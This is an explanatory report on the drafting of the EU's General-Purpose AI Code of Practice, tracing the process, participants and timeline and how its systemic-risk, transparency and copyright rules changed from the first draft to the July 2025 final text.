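# How the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was drafted, September 2024 to July 2025

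## What was the Code for, and how was its drafting organised?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It supplements the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. The Act sets out these companies' duties in broad terms, and the Code describes steps they can take to meet them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025 for the AI Office, the unit of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The AI Office published three drafts before the final text, and about 1,000 companies, organisations and individuals could comment on them. People still disagree about how much those comments, and the lobbying alongside them, shaped the result.

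### What the AI Act requires

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The model's provider is the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market. As a rule of thumb, the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which invited outsiders to join the drafting, counts a model as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on a large amount of data.

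Article 53 applies to every provider. A provider must keep technical documentation of its model up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give certain information to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on its model. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model presents systemic risk.

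Systemic risks, as the Act defines them, are large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Examples include risks to public health, security or fundamental rights that can spread through the many products built on one model. Article 55 sets extra duties for the providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack, and track, document and report serious incidents.

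The Act presumes that a model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users or level of autonomy.

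Both articles have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office's enforcement powers take effect one year later for new models and two years later for models already on the market, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### Why a code, and what a signature is worth

None of this specifies which tests to run or what a copyright policy should contain. In most EU product-safety law, harmonised standards provide this detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities take it to comply with the law unless they can show otherwise. Laura Caroli, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* why legislators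 chose a different route for general-purpose models. AI safety was a young field, few providers had the expertise to manage the risks, and the rules were to apply within twelve months, much faster than standards bodies work. Politics also played a part. According to MediaLaws' legal commentary *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, legislators added the rules on these models late in the negotiations and had little time to agree on them, so they left much of the content to later instruments.

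Article 56 instructed the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice covering at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The codes had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself, so providers could not count on avoiding detailed rules by letting the Code fail.

A provider that signs the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. In its *General FAQ* (2025), the European Commission commits to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. It also allows an initial period in which signatories that have not yet implemented everything are not automatically in breach. Signatories can withdraw at any time and must sign again to adopt an updated version.

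A provider that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties but must prove compliance by other adequate means, for instance with a gap analysis that compares its own measures with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. A provider can sign only some chapters, but it then loses the benefit of signing for the others. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so xAI must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

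Signing the Code does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act, although MediaLaws describes it that way. The Chairs wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, later settled the point by stating that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity. A signatory gets a recognised way to argue that it complies and a more predictable regulator, but not immunity.

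### The working groups and their Chairs

The AI Office gathered all eligible participants in a Plenary and divided it into four working groups. Participants could join as many groups as they liked. Each group had one chair and two vice-chairs, except the first, which had two co-chairs and two vice-chairs. These thirteen people, here called the Chairs, drafted the Code. The table lists their fields and posts as given in a September 2024 Commission notice that IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted.

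| Working group | Chair or co-chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (human-centric AI, ELLIS Alicante Foundation); Alexander Peukert (copyright law, Goethe University Frankfurt) | Rishi Bommasani (societal impact of general-purpose models, Stanford); Céline Castets-Renard (law of AI and digital technology, University of Ottawa) |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald (AI for science and medicine, Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi (standards for frontier AI, Oxford); Alexander Zacherl (independent systems designer, formerly at the UK AI Safety Institute and DeepMind) |
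| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (deep learning, Université de Montréal and Mila) | Daniel Privitera (AI policy, KIRA Center, Berlin); Nitarshan Rajkumar (AI research, Cambridge, formerly a UK government adviser) |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake (technology policy, Stanford, formerly a Member of the European Parliament) | Markus Anderljung (AI regulation and compute governance, Center for a New American Security); Anka Reuel (technical AI governance, Stanford) |

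Only group 1 worked on rules for all providers. Groups 2, 3 and 4, which had nine of the thirteen Chairs, worked on rules for the few companies whose models present systemic risk.

The AI Office picked the Chairs from academics and other independent experts who had volunteered. It looked for expertise, independence (including having no financial interests) and the ability to do the job, as well as a balance of gender and geography. Before the announcement, three Members of the European Parliament had raised concerns about the timing of the appointments and the international expertise of the people chosen, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. MediaLaws later objected that not all the Chairs were EU citizens or tied to EU institutions. The Commission's list gives a country outside the EU for only three of them (Bengio, Bommasani and Rajkumar), but at least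 seven worked or studied at universities in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom.

Caroli writes that the AI Office at first leaned towards a process behind closed doors and opened it up after "substantive public and political pressure", though she does not say who applied the pressure. If she is right, the AI Office had changed course by 30 July 2024, because the call it published that day already provided for the Plenary, the four groups and independent Chairs.

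### One drafting round, step by step

The AI Office ran a public consultation, and the Chairs held a first workshop with model providers on 23 October 2024. The Chairs drew on both to write the first draft, which the AI Office published on 14 November.

Plenary participants received the draft through an online platform. The working groups then met by video from 18 to 21 November, one group a day. The Chairs presented their progress, ran polls and took written questions, but few participants could speak. The Commission's announcement, reposted in the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), promised speaking time to "a balanced set of stakeholders", and MediaLaws reports ten preselected speakers per meeting, in groups of about 300. On 22 November the Chairs summarised the discussions for the full Plenary.

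Model providers also met the Chairs in provider workshops, without the other participants. The AI Office justified this by saying that the Code was addressed mainly to providers. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), discussion would follow Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard but not who said it, and the whole Plenary would receive "high-level" minutes. Other participants could therefore learn which subjects came up, but not which company had asked for what. Caroli predicted in November 2024 that the most relevant exchanges would take place in these workshops, and unequal access became one of the main complaints about the process.

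Written comments on the first draft closed at noon on 28 November, two weeks after publication. The Chairs presented their work to member state experts on 27 November, to the AI Board (the member state representatives who advise on the AI Act) on 10 December, and to a European Parliament working group on 11 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They had three weeks after comments closed to read 354 written submissions and produce the second draft, which came out on 19 December.

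Participants commented on the text but did not write it, and the Chairs decided what to do with each comment. There was no session at which participants negotiated the wording. In its call, the AI Office asked that the final Code reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly.

### Who "1,000 stakeholders" were

In its announcements, the Commission regularly credits the Code to input from around, or over, 1,000 stakeholders. The figure goes back to the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024, which had nearly 1,000 attendees according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). It measures who had access and is weak evidence of who contributed. By Caroli's breakdown, academics and individual experts made up more than two thirds of that meeting, industry 21 percent and model providers 4 percent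 (roughly forty participants).

Fewer people gave written input than joined the Plenary. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions. It ran for seven weeks, until 18 September 2024, and was open to people outside the Plenary, according to the questionnaire, which COMMUNIA (2024), an association that campaigns for the public domain, reproduced with its answers. The first draft drew 354 submissions and the second 336, so at most about a third of the Plenary commented on each draft. Many participants presumably commented on both, so adding the totals would not give a headcount. The Commission's announcement of the final text gives no number of submissions for the third draft, only the "over 1,000 stakeholders" again.

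### The calendar

| Version | Publication | Written comments due | Days to comment | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | Not stated |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | No comment round | – | – |

Participants had seven weeks to answer a questionnaire before there was a draft, then two weeks to comment on the first draft. They had 27 days for the second draft, but that period included Christmas and New Year. The meetings on the second draft ran from 13 to 17 January, and the governance group and the copyright half of group 1 met only after the deadline for written comments had passed.

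The first draft came out a week later than the European Commission had announced, and the third was delayed longer. The AI Office expected to publish the third draft in the week of 17 February 2025 but did so on 11 March, and Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* noted the delay at the time. Working groups met again in the week of 17 March, and providers had a workshop a week later, their fourth according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office had planned to finish the Code in April, but the legal deadline of 2 May also passed without one. MediaLaws attributes the pause to the volume of criticism of the third draft and reports that providers were consulted during it.

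The final text appeared on 10 July, ten weeks late and just over three weeks before the duties began to apply. Redrafting had taken more than three months after comments on the third draft closed, by far the longest stretch in the process. The Plenary had no further draft to comment on during that time.

### Adequacy and "general validity"

Article 56 required an official assessment of whether the finished Code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) records that the Commission and the AI Board each found it adequate on 1 August 2025. Those duties took effect the next day. The Code had no key performance indicators for tracking commitments, which Article 56 requires "as appropriate", but the Commission accepted this for the time being.

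Under the original Article 56, the Commission could also give the Code a stronger form of approval, "general validity" throughout the EU, by an implementing act (a binding decision that applies an existing law). Caroli expected this to bring companies something close to a presumption of conformity. On its current page about the Code, the Commission mentions no such act and still calls the Code an adequate voluntary tool. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), deleted the power to grant general validity, on the reasoning that codes with such limited legal effect do not strictly need approval by implementing act. Under the Omnibus, the Commission also now decides alone whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. Providers can still rely on a code that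 has passed that assessment, and the Commission keeps its power to write common rules if a code proves inadequate.

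## How did the rules on systemic risk change from draft to draft?

The Chairs loosened some of the rules on systemic risk and tightened others. Between the first draft and the final text, they cut the list of risks that every signatory must assess from six to four and weakened the duties to protect whistleblowers and publish safety documents. They also replaced a vague promise of outside testing with a default requirement that has exceptions, and barred a signatory from releasing a model if it judges the model's risks unacceptable. The final text restored several duties that the Chairs had dropped or cut back in the third draft.

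### From 22 measures to ten commitments

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had 22 measures, 17 of them on systemic risk. Many came with a box of open questions, because the Chairs had not yet settled basic points such as which criteria make a risk systemic or who would qualify as an outside evaluator.

In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chairs rearranged the material into 21 commitments, 19 of them on systemic risk. Each commitment had measures and, in many cases, key performance indicators (KPIs). One KPI was the percentage of Commitments 6 to 21 for which a company had written procedures into its safety framework. The target was 100 percent, which a company could have reached even if all its procedures were poor.

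The Chairs removed the KPIs from the third draft and told participants not to expect them in the final text. The reason they gave most often, in notes that the European Commission published with that draft, was "specification gaming", which means meeting the letter of a target while missing its purpose. They also thought that counting engineering hours, as one KPI did, didn't suit the size or structure of many providers. Some participants had mistaken the KPIs on internal responsibilities for compulsory requirements. The Chairs made the reporting duties more precise instead. Removing the KPIs did little to loosen the rules, since the Chairs had always called the KPIs preliminary, but the AI Office lost a common set of figures it might have used to compare companies.

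The third draft had two commitments for all providers and 16 on systemic risk. The systemic risk chapter of the final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), has ten. Most of the drop came from merging commitments. External assessment, for example, no longer has its own commitment, but an appendix still requires it. Protection against retaliation was moved into a list of examples, which weakened it considerably.

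### The risks every signatory must assess

All four versions list risks that a signatory must assess, whatever it thinks of its own model. The signatory must fully assess other risks only if it identifies them as systemic.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
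| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Consider as appropriate | Must consider |
| Other risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy | May consider | Must consider | Consider as appropriate | Must consider |

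The first draft treated automated AI research as a separate risk, out of concern that AI models could greatly speed up AI development, with unpredictable results. Signatories must still consider this, but as one way people could lose control of a model, so the change was mostly a reorganisation.

The scope of the manipulation risk changed more. The first draft covered large-scale disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". In the third draft, the Chairs narrowed the risk to distorting people's behaviour so that they take harmful decisions they would not otherwise have taken. The final definition covers beliefs as well as behaviour and mentions harm to democratic processes, but leaves out most of the broader social effects in the first draft.

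Discrimination was the only risk removed from the mandatory list altogether. The Chairs explained in the third draft that they had limited the list to risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", the AI Act's term for the capabilities of the most advanced models. They said that some of the risks they had left out were serious, but that other parts of the Act, or other laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation, dealt with them better.

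This argument has some merit, because a much simpler model can also discriminate, for instance when an employer uses it to screen job applicants. However, the Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions fundamental rights, and the Chairs had warned in the second draft that one model could pass discriminatory patterns on to many downstream systems. The Chairs could therefore remove discrimination from the list under the legal definition, but it did not clearly require them to.

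Under the final text, a signatory must first list the risks that its model could pose. It must consider five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and draw on examples such as discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. It then checks whether each risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. If it concludes that a risk is systemic, it must analyse that risk as thoroughly as the four on the mandatory list.

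A company can therefore consider discrimination, conclude that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and assess it no further. The company's report to the AI Office must describe how it identified risks, which gives the AI Office a basis for questioning that conclusion. The rule is looser on discrimination than in the first two drafts, but stricter on other fundamental rights than in the first draft, where signatories "may" identify further risks such as large-scale privacy infringements. On those rights it is closer to the second draft, where signatories "commit to considering" such risks.

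In a note in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that parts of the list of systemic risks might belong in the Office's own guidelines rather than in the Code, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for providers that sign the Code and those that do not.

### Outside testing before release

In an external assessment, qualified people independent of a model's provider test the model for systemic risks. The AI Act does not expressly require this, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out. External assessment was still "fiercely contested" in March 2025, according to the think tank interface (2025), which argued that stringent outside assessments were vital to protect citizens' rights and the integrity of companies' safety processes. Technology industry groups called the assessments in the third draft "burdensome",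 according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*.

A hypothetical example shows how the rule changed. A company has sold Model A in the EU since early 2025. In early 2026 it wants to release Model B, a newly trained model that scores clearly higher than Model A on tests of biological weapons knowledge but no higher on any other test.

The first draft would have required the company to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and outside evaluators. Model B would presumably have needed some testing, but the company could not have known how much, because the duty applied "as appropriate" and the Chairs were still asking participants when testing before release would be unnecessary or counterproductive. The Chairs acknowledged that the evaluation industry was immature, but they had not decided what a company should do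 if it found no suitable evaluator.

In the second draft, the Chairs added an exception. According to their later notes, a provider might not need outside assessors before release if it had "sufficient evidence" that its model was similar to another. The company would have struggled to argue this for Model B because of its biology scores. Participants asked the Chairs to define similarity and sufficient evidence. Some also objected to the Chairs naming the AI Office as a possible evaluator. A regulator that tests models before release comes close to licensing them, and the Act contains no licensing step. The Chairs replied that the AI Office would not necessarily have a role before release and that providers could choose any qualified assessor.

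The third draft was much more definite. Outside assessors had to examine every systemic risk the company had identified, unless the new model was at least as safe as a suitable model already on the market or was a safe derivative of one. To count as equally safe, the new model could not score higher than the existing one on any relevant benchmark. Model B would have failed this test because of its biology scores, so outsiders would also have had to assess it for cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control.

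The Chairs also made several concessions to critics in that draft. The duty would start only on 2 November 2025, three months after the Act's own rules, because some participants still thought there were too few capable evaluators. A provider could turn down an evaluator who would not agree to protect confidential information, even if that left it with no evaluator. In response to complaints about missing detail, they also set out the qualifications, access and time evaluators need, and suggested at least 20 business days for most assessments.

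Under the final text, the company compares the two models one risk at a time. Model B needs outside evaluators for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company can skip them for the other three mandatory risks if it foresees no materially different way for harm to occur and has no other reason to think Model B is more dangerous than Model A. If the improvement in biology were minor and did not materially raise the risk, Model B would need no outside evaluation. Samwald and colleagues also reduced what outsiders have to do. The third draft required independent "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while the final text requires only the model evaluations. An outside team can therefore test what Model B can do without reviewing the company's overall conclusion that the risk is acceptable.

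Both the third draft and the final text let the company release Model B without a qualified evaluator if it has first made a real effort to find one, for example through a public call. The minimum length of that call rose from two weeks in the third draft to 20 business days in the final text, which gives the figure only as an example. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the missing evaluation to the AI Office.

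The final rule is clearer and harder to ignore than the first draft's, because a company now needs a specific reason to go without outside evaluators. It is mostly looser than the third draft's, although the three-month grace period has gone. The main exception also depends on comparing a model with an older one that may never have had an outside evaluation. In the third draft's list of commitments, the Chairs described exempt models as "sufficiently safe", but in practice a model qualified by being no riskier than one already on the market. Under the final text, a company can use any of its own models that was on sale before July 2025 for the comparison, unless there are reasonable grounds to think that the older model's risks are unacceptable.

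Outside researchers also get access after release. The third draft required signatories to offer free research credits and access to model versions without certain safeguards. The final text adds access to the model's chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before they answer), where available. Signatories may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, but they can now normally delay publication of findings for 30 business days (about six weeks), up from 30 days. A model that is no riskier than an earlier one is exempt from this duty too.

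### Safety frameworks and risk tiers

Every version requires signatories to write a safety framework that explains how they will assess and reduce systemic risks. Most frameworks depend on risk tiers, levels of danger that each company defines in advance. In an example from the third draft, a model reaches an unacceptable tier if it can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts.

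The second draft required companies to define an unacceptable tier for every systemic risk they identified, and the tiers had to follow a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". In the third draft, the Chairs made tiers compulsory only for the four listed risks and dropped the common scale, which they said contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. The final text again requires tiers for every identified risk, but companies can use other criteria for risks outside those four if tiers are unsuitable. Companies no longer have to label a tier unacceptable, but they must define at least one tier that the model has not reached and justify how their criteria keep the risk acceptable.

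The rule on release became stricter. Under the first draft, a company could set conditions for going ahead with a model it would otherwise have stopped, and a cost-benefit analysis could be enough. Under the third draft, a company would compare a model's risks with its own criteria to "inform the decision" on whether to proceed. In the final text, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. Companies still set the criteria themselves, so the rule's strength depends on how closely the AI Office examines those criteria.

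The Chairs also restored some regular checks in the final text. In the third draft, they had dropped a fixed six-month cycle for repeating evaluations, to avoid unnecessary work, and a separate assessment of whether companies were following their own frameworks. Companies must now update the safety reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies. They must also record any breaches of their framework.

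The AI Office will learn less about models during development, however. Under the third draft, it would have received an assessment of each planned model, with forecasts of its capabilities, within four weeks of learning that the model met the threshold for systemic risk. The final text has no equivalent. The company must have its framework ready by that four-week deadline, but the report on the model is due only when the model goes on the market. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay.

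On cybersecurity, the third draft tied the minimum level of protection to a scale from the research organisation RAND. Under the final text, companies define their own security goal, but that goal must include protection against insiders and criminal groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with a budget of up to €1 million. This gives companies more freedom to choose their methods without clearly lowering the minimum. The rules on serious incidents became stricter, at least on record-keeping. Companies had to keep relevant records for 12 months under the second draft, 36 months under the third and five years under the final text.

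### Whistleblowers and public disclosure

The first draft committed signatories to setting up whistleblowing channels, giving staff "appropriate" protection and telling them about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, if one existed. In the second draft, the Chairs summarised the duties in the EU's Whistleblower Directive, but some participants feared that a second version of the same rules would cause legal confusion. In the third draft, the Chairs replaced the summary with a short, separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. They did this partly because participants had worried about companies with fewer than 50 employees, which the Directive does not cover.

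The final text describes retaliation in more detail, listing dismissal, demotion, legal action and hostile working conditions. But it includes the absence of retaliation only as one example of a "healthy risk culture", alongside staff surveys and clear communication from managers. Signatories must promote such a culture but do not separately promise to avoid retaliation. The Directive still protects the people it covers, so the change matters most to workers outside its scope.

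The duty to publish safety documents also became weaker. The first draft required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions where publication would increase systemic risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. The second draft had a similar duty. In the third draft, the Chairs limited the duty to cases where publication was necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They said this fitted the AI Act better, but noted that publishing such documents was already common practice in the industry.

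The final text keeps that condition and requires only summaries. A company does not have to publish a summary for a model that is no riskier than an earlier one. It can also remove sensitive commercial information. The first and third drafts required it to weigh the loss against the benefit to society first, but the final text does not. The AI Office receives the full reports, except for redactions that national security laws require, but outside researchers and the public may see only a summary or nothing.

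## How did the transparency and copyright rules change from draft to draft?

The copyright rules became much shorter, but only some of them became weaker. The Chairs dropped the duty to check datasets that a company buys from others, and tightened several duties for companies that collect data from the web themselves. They also turned the table of required transparency information into a standard form, and eventually let providers leave a model's energy use blank in some cases. The copyright rules cover every signatory, while the transparency rules exempt open-source models unless they present systemic risk.

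### Text and data mining, and robots.txt

Training a model involves copying huge numbers of texts, images and recordings, which normally requires the copyright holder's consent. EU law makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns or other information. A company can use this exception only if it has lawful access to the work and the copyright holder has not expressly reserved the right to mine it (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*). If a newspaper publisher makes such a rights reservation, an AI company needs a licence to mine its articles. Scientific research is exempt from these reservations.

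Copyright holders can reserve their rights in online works in a machine-readable form. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists the pages that crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) should not visit. The file works only if the company running the crawler chooses to obey it. It also applies to a website rather than to a work. A musician whose songs are on a video platform cannot edit the platform's robots.txt file, which is why COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls robots.txt unsuitable for much music and film.

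The AI Act requires providers to have a policy for finding and respecting reservations of rights, even if they train their models outside the EU. The Code explains what that policy should contain.

### Eleven measures, then six, then five

The European Commission's first draft had three copyright measures, divided into twelve sub-measures. The second draft had eleven measures, which were merged into six in the third. The final text has five because the measure on third-party datasets was deleted. The table shows how the other main duties changed.

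| Duty | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful access | Ensure it | Reasonable and proportionate efforts | Do not bypass paywalls or similar barriers | Do not bypass paywalls or similar barriers |
| Robots.txt | Follow it | Follow it | Follow it | Follow it |
| Other machine-readable reservations | Best efforts | Best efforts | Best efforts | Follow those that meet set conditions |
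| Pirate sites | Reasonable measures to exclude | Reasonable and proportionate measures to exclude | Reasonable efforts to exclude officially recognised sites | Exclude officially recognised sites |
| Search visibility of sites that block AI crawlers | Protect it | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Infringing output | Reasonable measures | Best efforts against overfitting | Reasonable efforts against memorisation | Appropriate and proportionate safeguards |
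| Ban on infringing uses | None | Mandatory | Mandatory, except for open-source models | Mandatory, but open-source providers only warn users |
| Complaints | Voluntary | Accept complaints about use of works | Accept complaints about breaches of the copyright rules | Accept and act on complaints about breaches of the copyright rules |

### Datasets bought from third parties

Suppose a company wants to buy ten million news articles that a data broker has already scraped from the web.

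The first draft committed companies to carrying out reasonable copyright due diligence before signing a contract with a data broker, and encouraged them to ask how the broker had dealt with rights reservations.

The European Commission's second draft was the most demanding. The company would "commit to undertaking" due diligence and to making "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to obtain assurances from the broker. These had to cover the articles' copyright status, lawful access and the limits of the mining exception. The company then had to make similar efforts to check whether they were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, it would assess the dataset itself, using the broker's description and random samples, though it did not have to check every article.

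Under the third draft, the company would "make reasonable efforts to obtain" information only about whether the broker's crawlers had followed robots.txt. Checking the broker's website might have been enough. The measure did not specify what the company should do if the crawlers had not followed robots.txt.

The final text has no measure on such datasets. Peukert and Castets-Renard added only a reminder that copyright law still applies to content scraped by third parties. The company could therefore buy the articles without asking the broker anything and still keep its commitments under the copyright chapter, though a court might find that it had broken copyright law. If it instead hired the broker to crawl the web on its behalf, the Code's crawling rules would apply.

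COMMUNIA reports that, at the last Plenary session, the chair responsible for copyright said the Chairs were considering dropping the measure because all categories of stakeholders had criticised it. The deletion spared providers some work, but given this account, it is hard to see it as a concession to providers alone. Some critics presumably thought the third draft's version was too weak to be useful, while others objected to having any such duty.

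### How much did the third draft weaken the rules?

Several organisations thought the third draft had weakened the copyright rules. Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish rightsholder group, wrote in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that the measures had been "further diluted", and COMMUNIA wrote in *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025) that the chapter's ambitions had been "toned down quite a bit". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) described the change on datasets as a move from due diligence to reasonable efforts.

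The wording supports the general complaint better than it supports Taylor Wessing's contrast. The second draft required due diligence, but it defined most of the work as "reasonable and proportionate efforts", and the measure's title began "Make reasonable efforts". The third draft weakened the measure mainly by requiring the company to find out only about compliance with robots.txt, rather than with copyright law in general.

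The European Commission's third draft lowered the standard of effort for preventing overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples so closely that it can reproduce them. The second draft required "best efforts" to prevent overfitting and, in a separate measure, required companies to ban copyright-infringing uses in their terms. In the third draft, the Chairs combined these duties into one measure and asked only for "reasonable efforts" to limit memorisation. The ban remained mandatory but no longer applied to open-source models.

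On lawful access, the third draft replaced a broad duty to make reasonable efforts with a narrower but absolute ban on bypassing paywalls and similar barriers. The Chairs had already weakened the rules in the second draft, softening the original duty to "ensure" lawful access and making the protection of search visibility voluntary.

### Objections to particular clauses

One of the main disputes was over how firmly the Code should require companies to respect rights reservations made by means other than robots.txt. By COMMUNIA's account, the copyright chair insisted throughout the drafting that the Code could firmly require compliance only with robots.txt, the only international standard available, and could require no more than "best efforts" for other methods. COMMUNIA and rightsholders wanted a full commitment that would also cover future standards. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed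 out that the legal duty to respect reservations is absolute, so a company that trained its models in the EU could follow the third draft and still lose the protection of the text and data mining exception.

The Chairs removed "best efforts" from the final text, and COMMUNIA welcomed the change. But the commitment covers a protocol only if a standards organisation has adopted it, or if it is technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in EU-level talks that include AI providers. Providers therefore have some influence over which newer protocols they must follow. Under the first draft, larger providers would have had to join talks on standards if the Commission invited them, and the Commission could have published the solutions it expected them to honour. Joining these talks has been voluntary since the second draft.

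Rättighetsalliansen objected most strongly to the third draft's clause on pirate sites, which covered only sites that courts or public authorities had recognised as such. The group argued that court cases take so long that companies could scrape many pirate sites in the meantime and gain access to almost any book, film or game. The final text does not meet this objection, because it still requires official recognition. But it requires companies to exclude the recognised sites outright, and it covers sites that also have substantial legitimate uses, which the second and third drafts left out.

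The clause on search visibility concerns publishers that get readers through search engines. If blocking a company's AI crawler also lowered a newspaper's ranking in that company's search results, the newspaper might decide not to block it. The first draft required companies with search engines to take appropriate measures against this. The final text only encourages such measures, and only against direct adverse effects on indexing.

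The rules on infringing output drew criticism from providers and civil society organisations. The first draft encouraged providers to make business customers promise to take measures against output "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works. COMMUNIA argued that customers would in effect need output filters, which could threaten fundamental rights. A filter that blocks anything similar to a protected work may also block a lawful quotation or parody. COMMUNIA still objected to the second draft, which aimed to prevent similar output by changing the model itself, but welcomed the third draft's focus on memorisation.

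The Chairs then dropped memorisation too. According to COMMUNIA, the chair explained that the word was a technical term without a legal definition. The final text instead requires safeguards against output that reproduces training content "in an infringing manner". This rule is closer to copyright law and, unlike the third draft's, is not limited to models that infringe repeatedly. But it gives engineers a less definite target, because whether a copy infringes can depend on how someone uses it.

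The second draft would have let a photographer complain that a company had trained its model on her pictures without permission, although small and medium-sized companies would not have had to accept such complaints. The third draft limited complaints to breaches of the Code's copyright section, and Rättighetsalliansen objected. Under the final text, the photographer can complain that a crawler ignored her website's robots.txt file. If the company bought her pictures in a ready-made dataset, she has no clear ground for a complaint, because the Code no longer has a measure on those datasets. But the final text added a duty to handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

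COMMUNIA also criticised the loss of public information about copyright compliance. Its *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) was subtitled "copyright transparency is unwanted, and it shows", and it later wrote that the final text had left behind "all public disclosure commitments". This is true of the summary of a company's copyright policy, which companies had to publish under the second draft but may keep private under the final text. The claim is too strong for information about crawlers, because the third draft mentioned publication only as an example of how to inform rightsholders, whereas the final text commits signatories to inform them "by making public such information" and to offer automatic notice of updates.

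### From a table to the Model Documentation Form

Sub-Measure 5.4 of the first draft would have required companies to tell the AI Office, on request, where their data came from and what permissions they had to use protected works. The Chairs dropped it in the second draft, but that draft's documentation rules covered some of the same information. Companies were to give the names of crawlers and any methods used to deal with copyrighted material in the data. The final documentation form includes neither item. Companies use it to explain how they obtained the rights to data from third parties, unless their public summary of training content already does.

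Dropping Sub-Measure 5.4 also helped open-source providers. Most of them are exempt from the documentation rules, but Sub-Measure 5.4 was a copyright rule and would have applied to them. Under the final text, the exempt providers do not have to tell the AI Office how they obtained the rights to third-party data. The copyright rules still require them to publish information about any crawlers they use.

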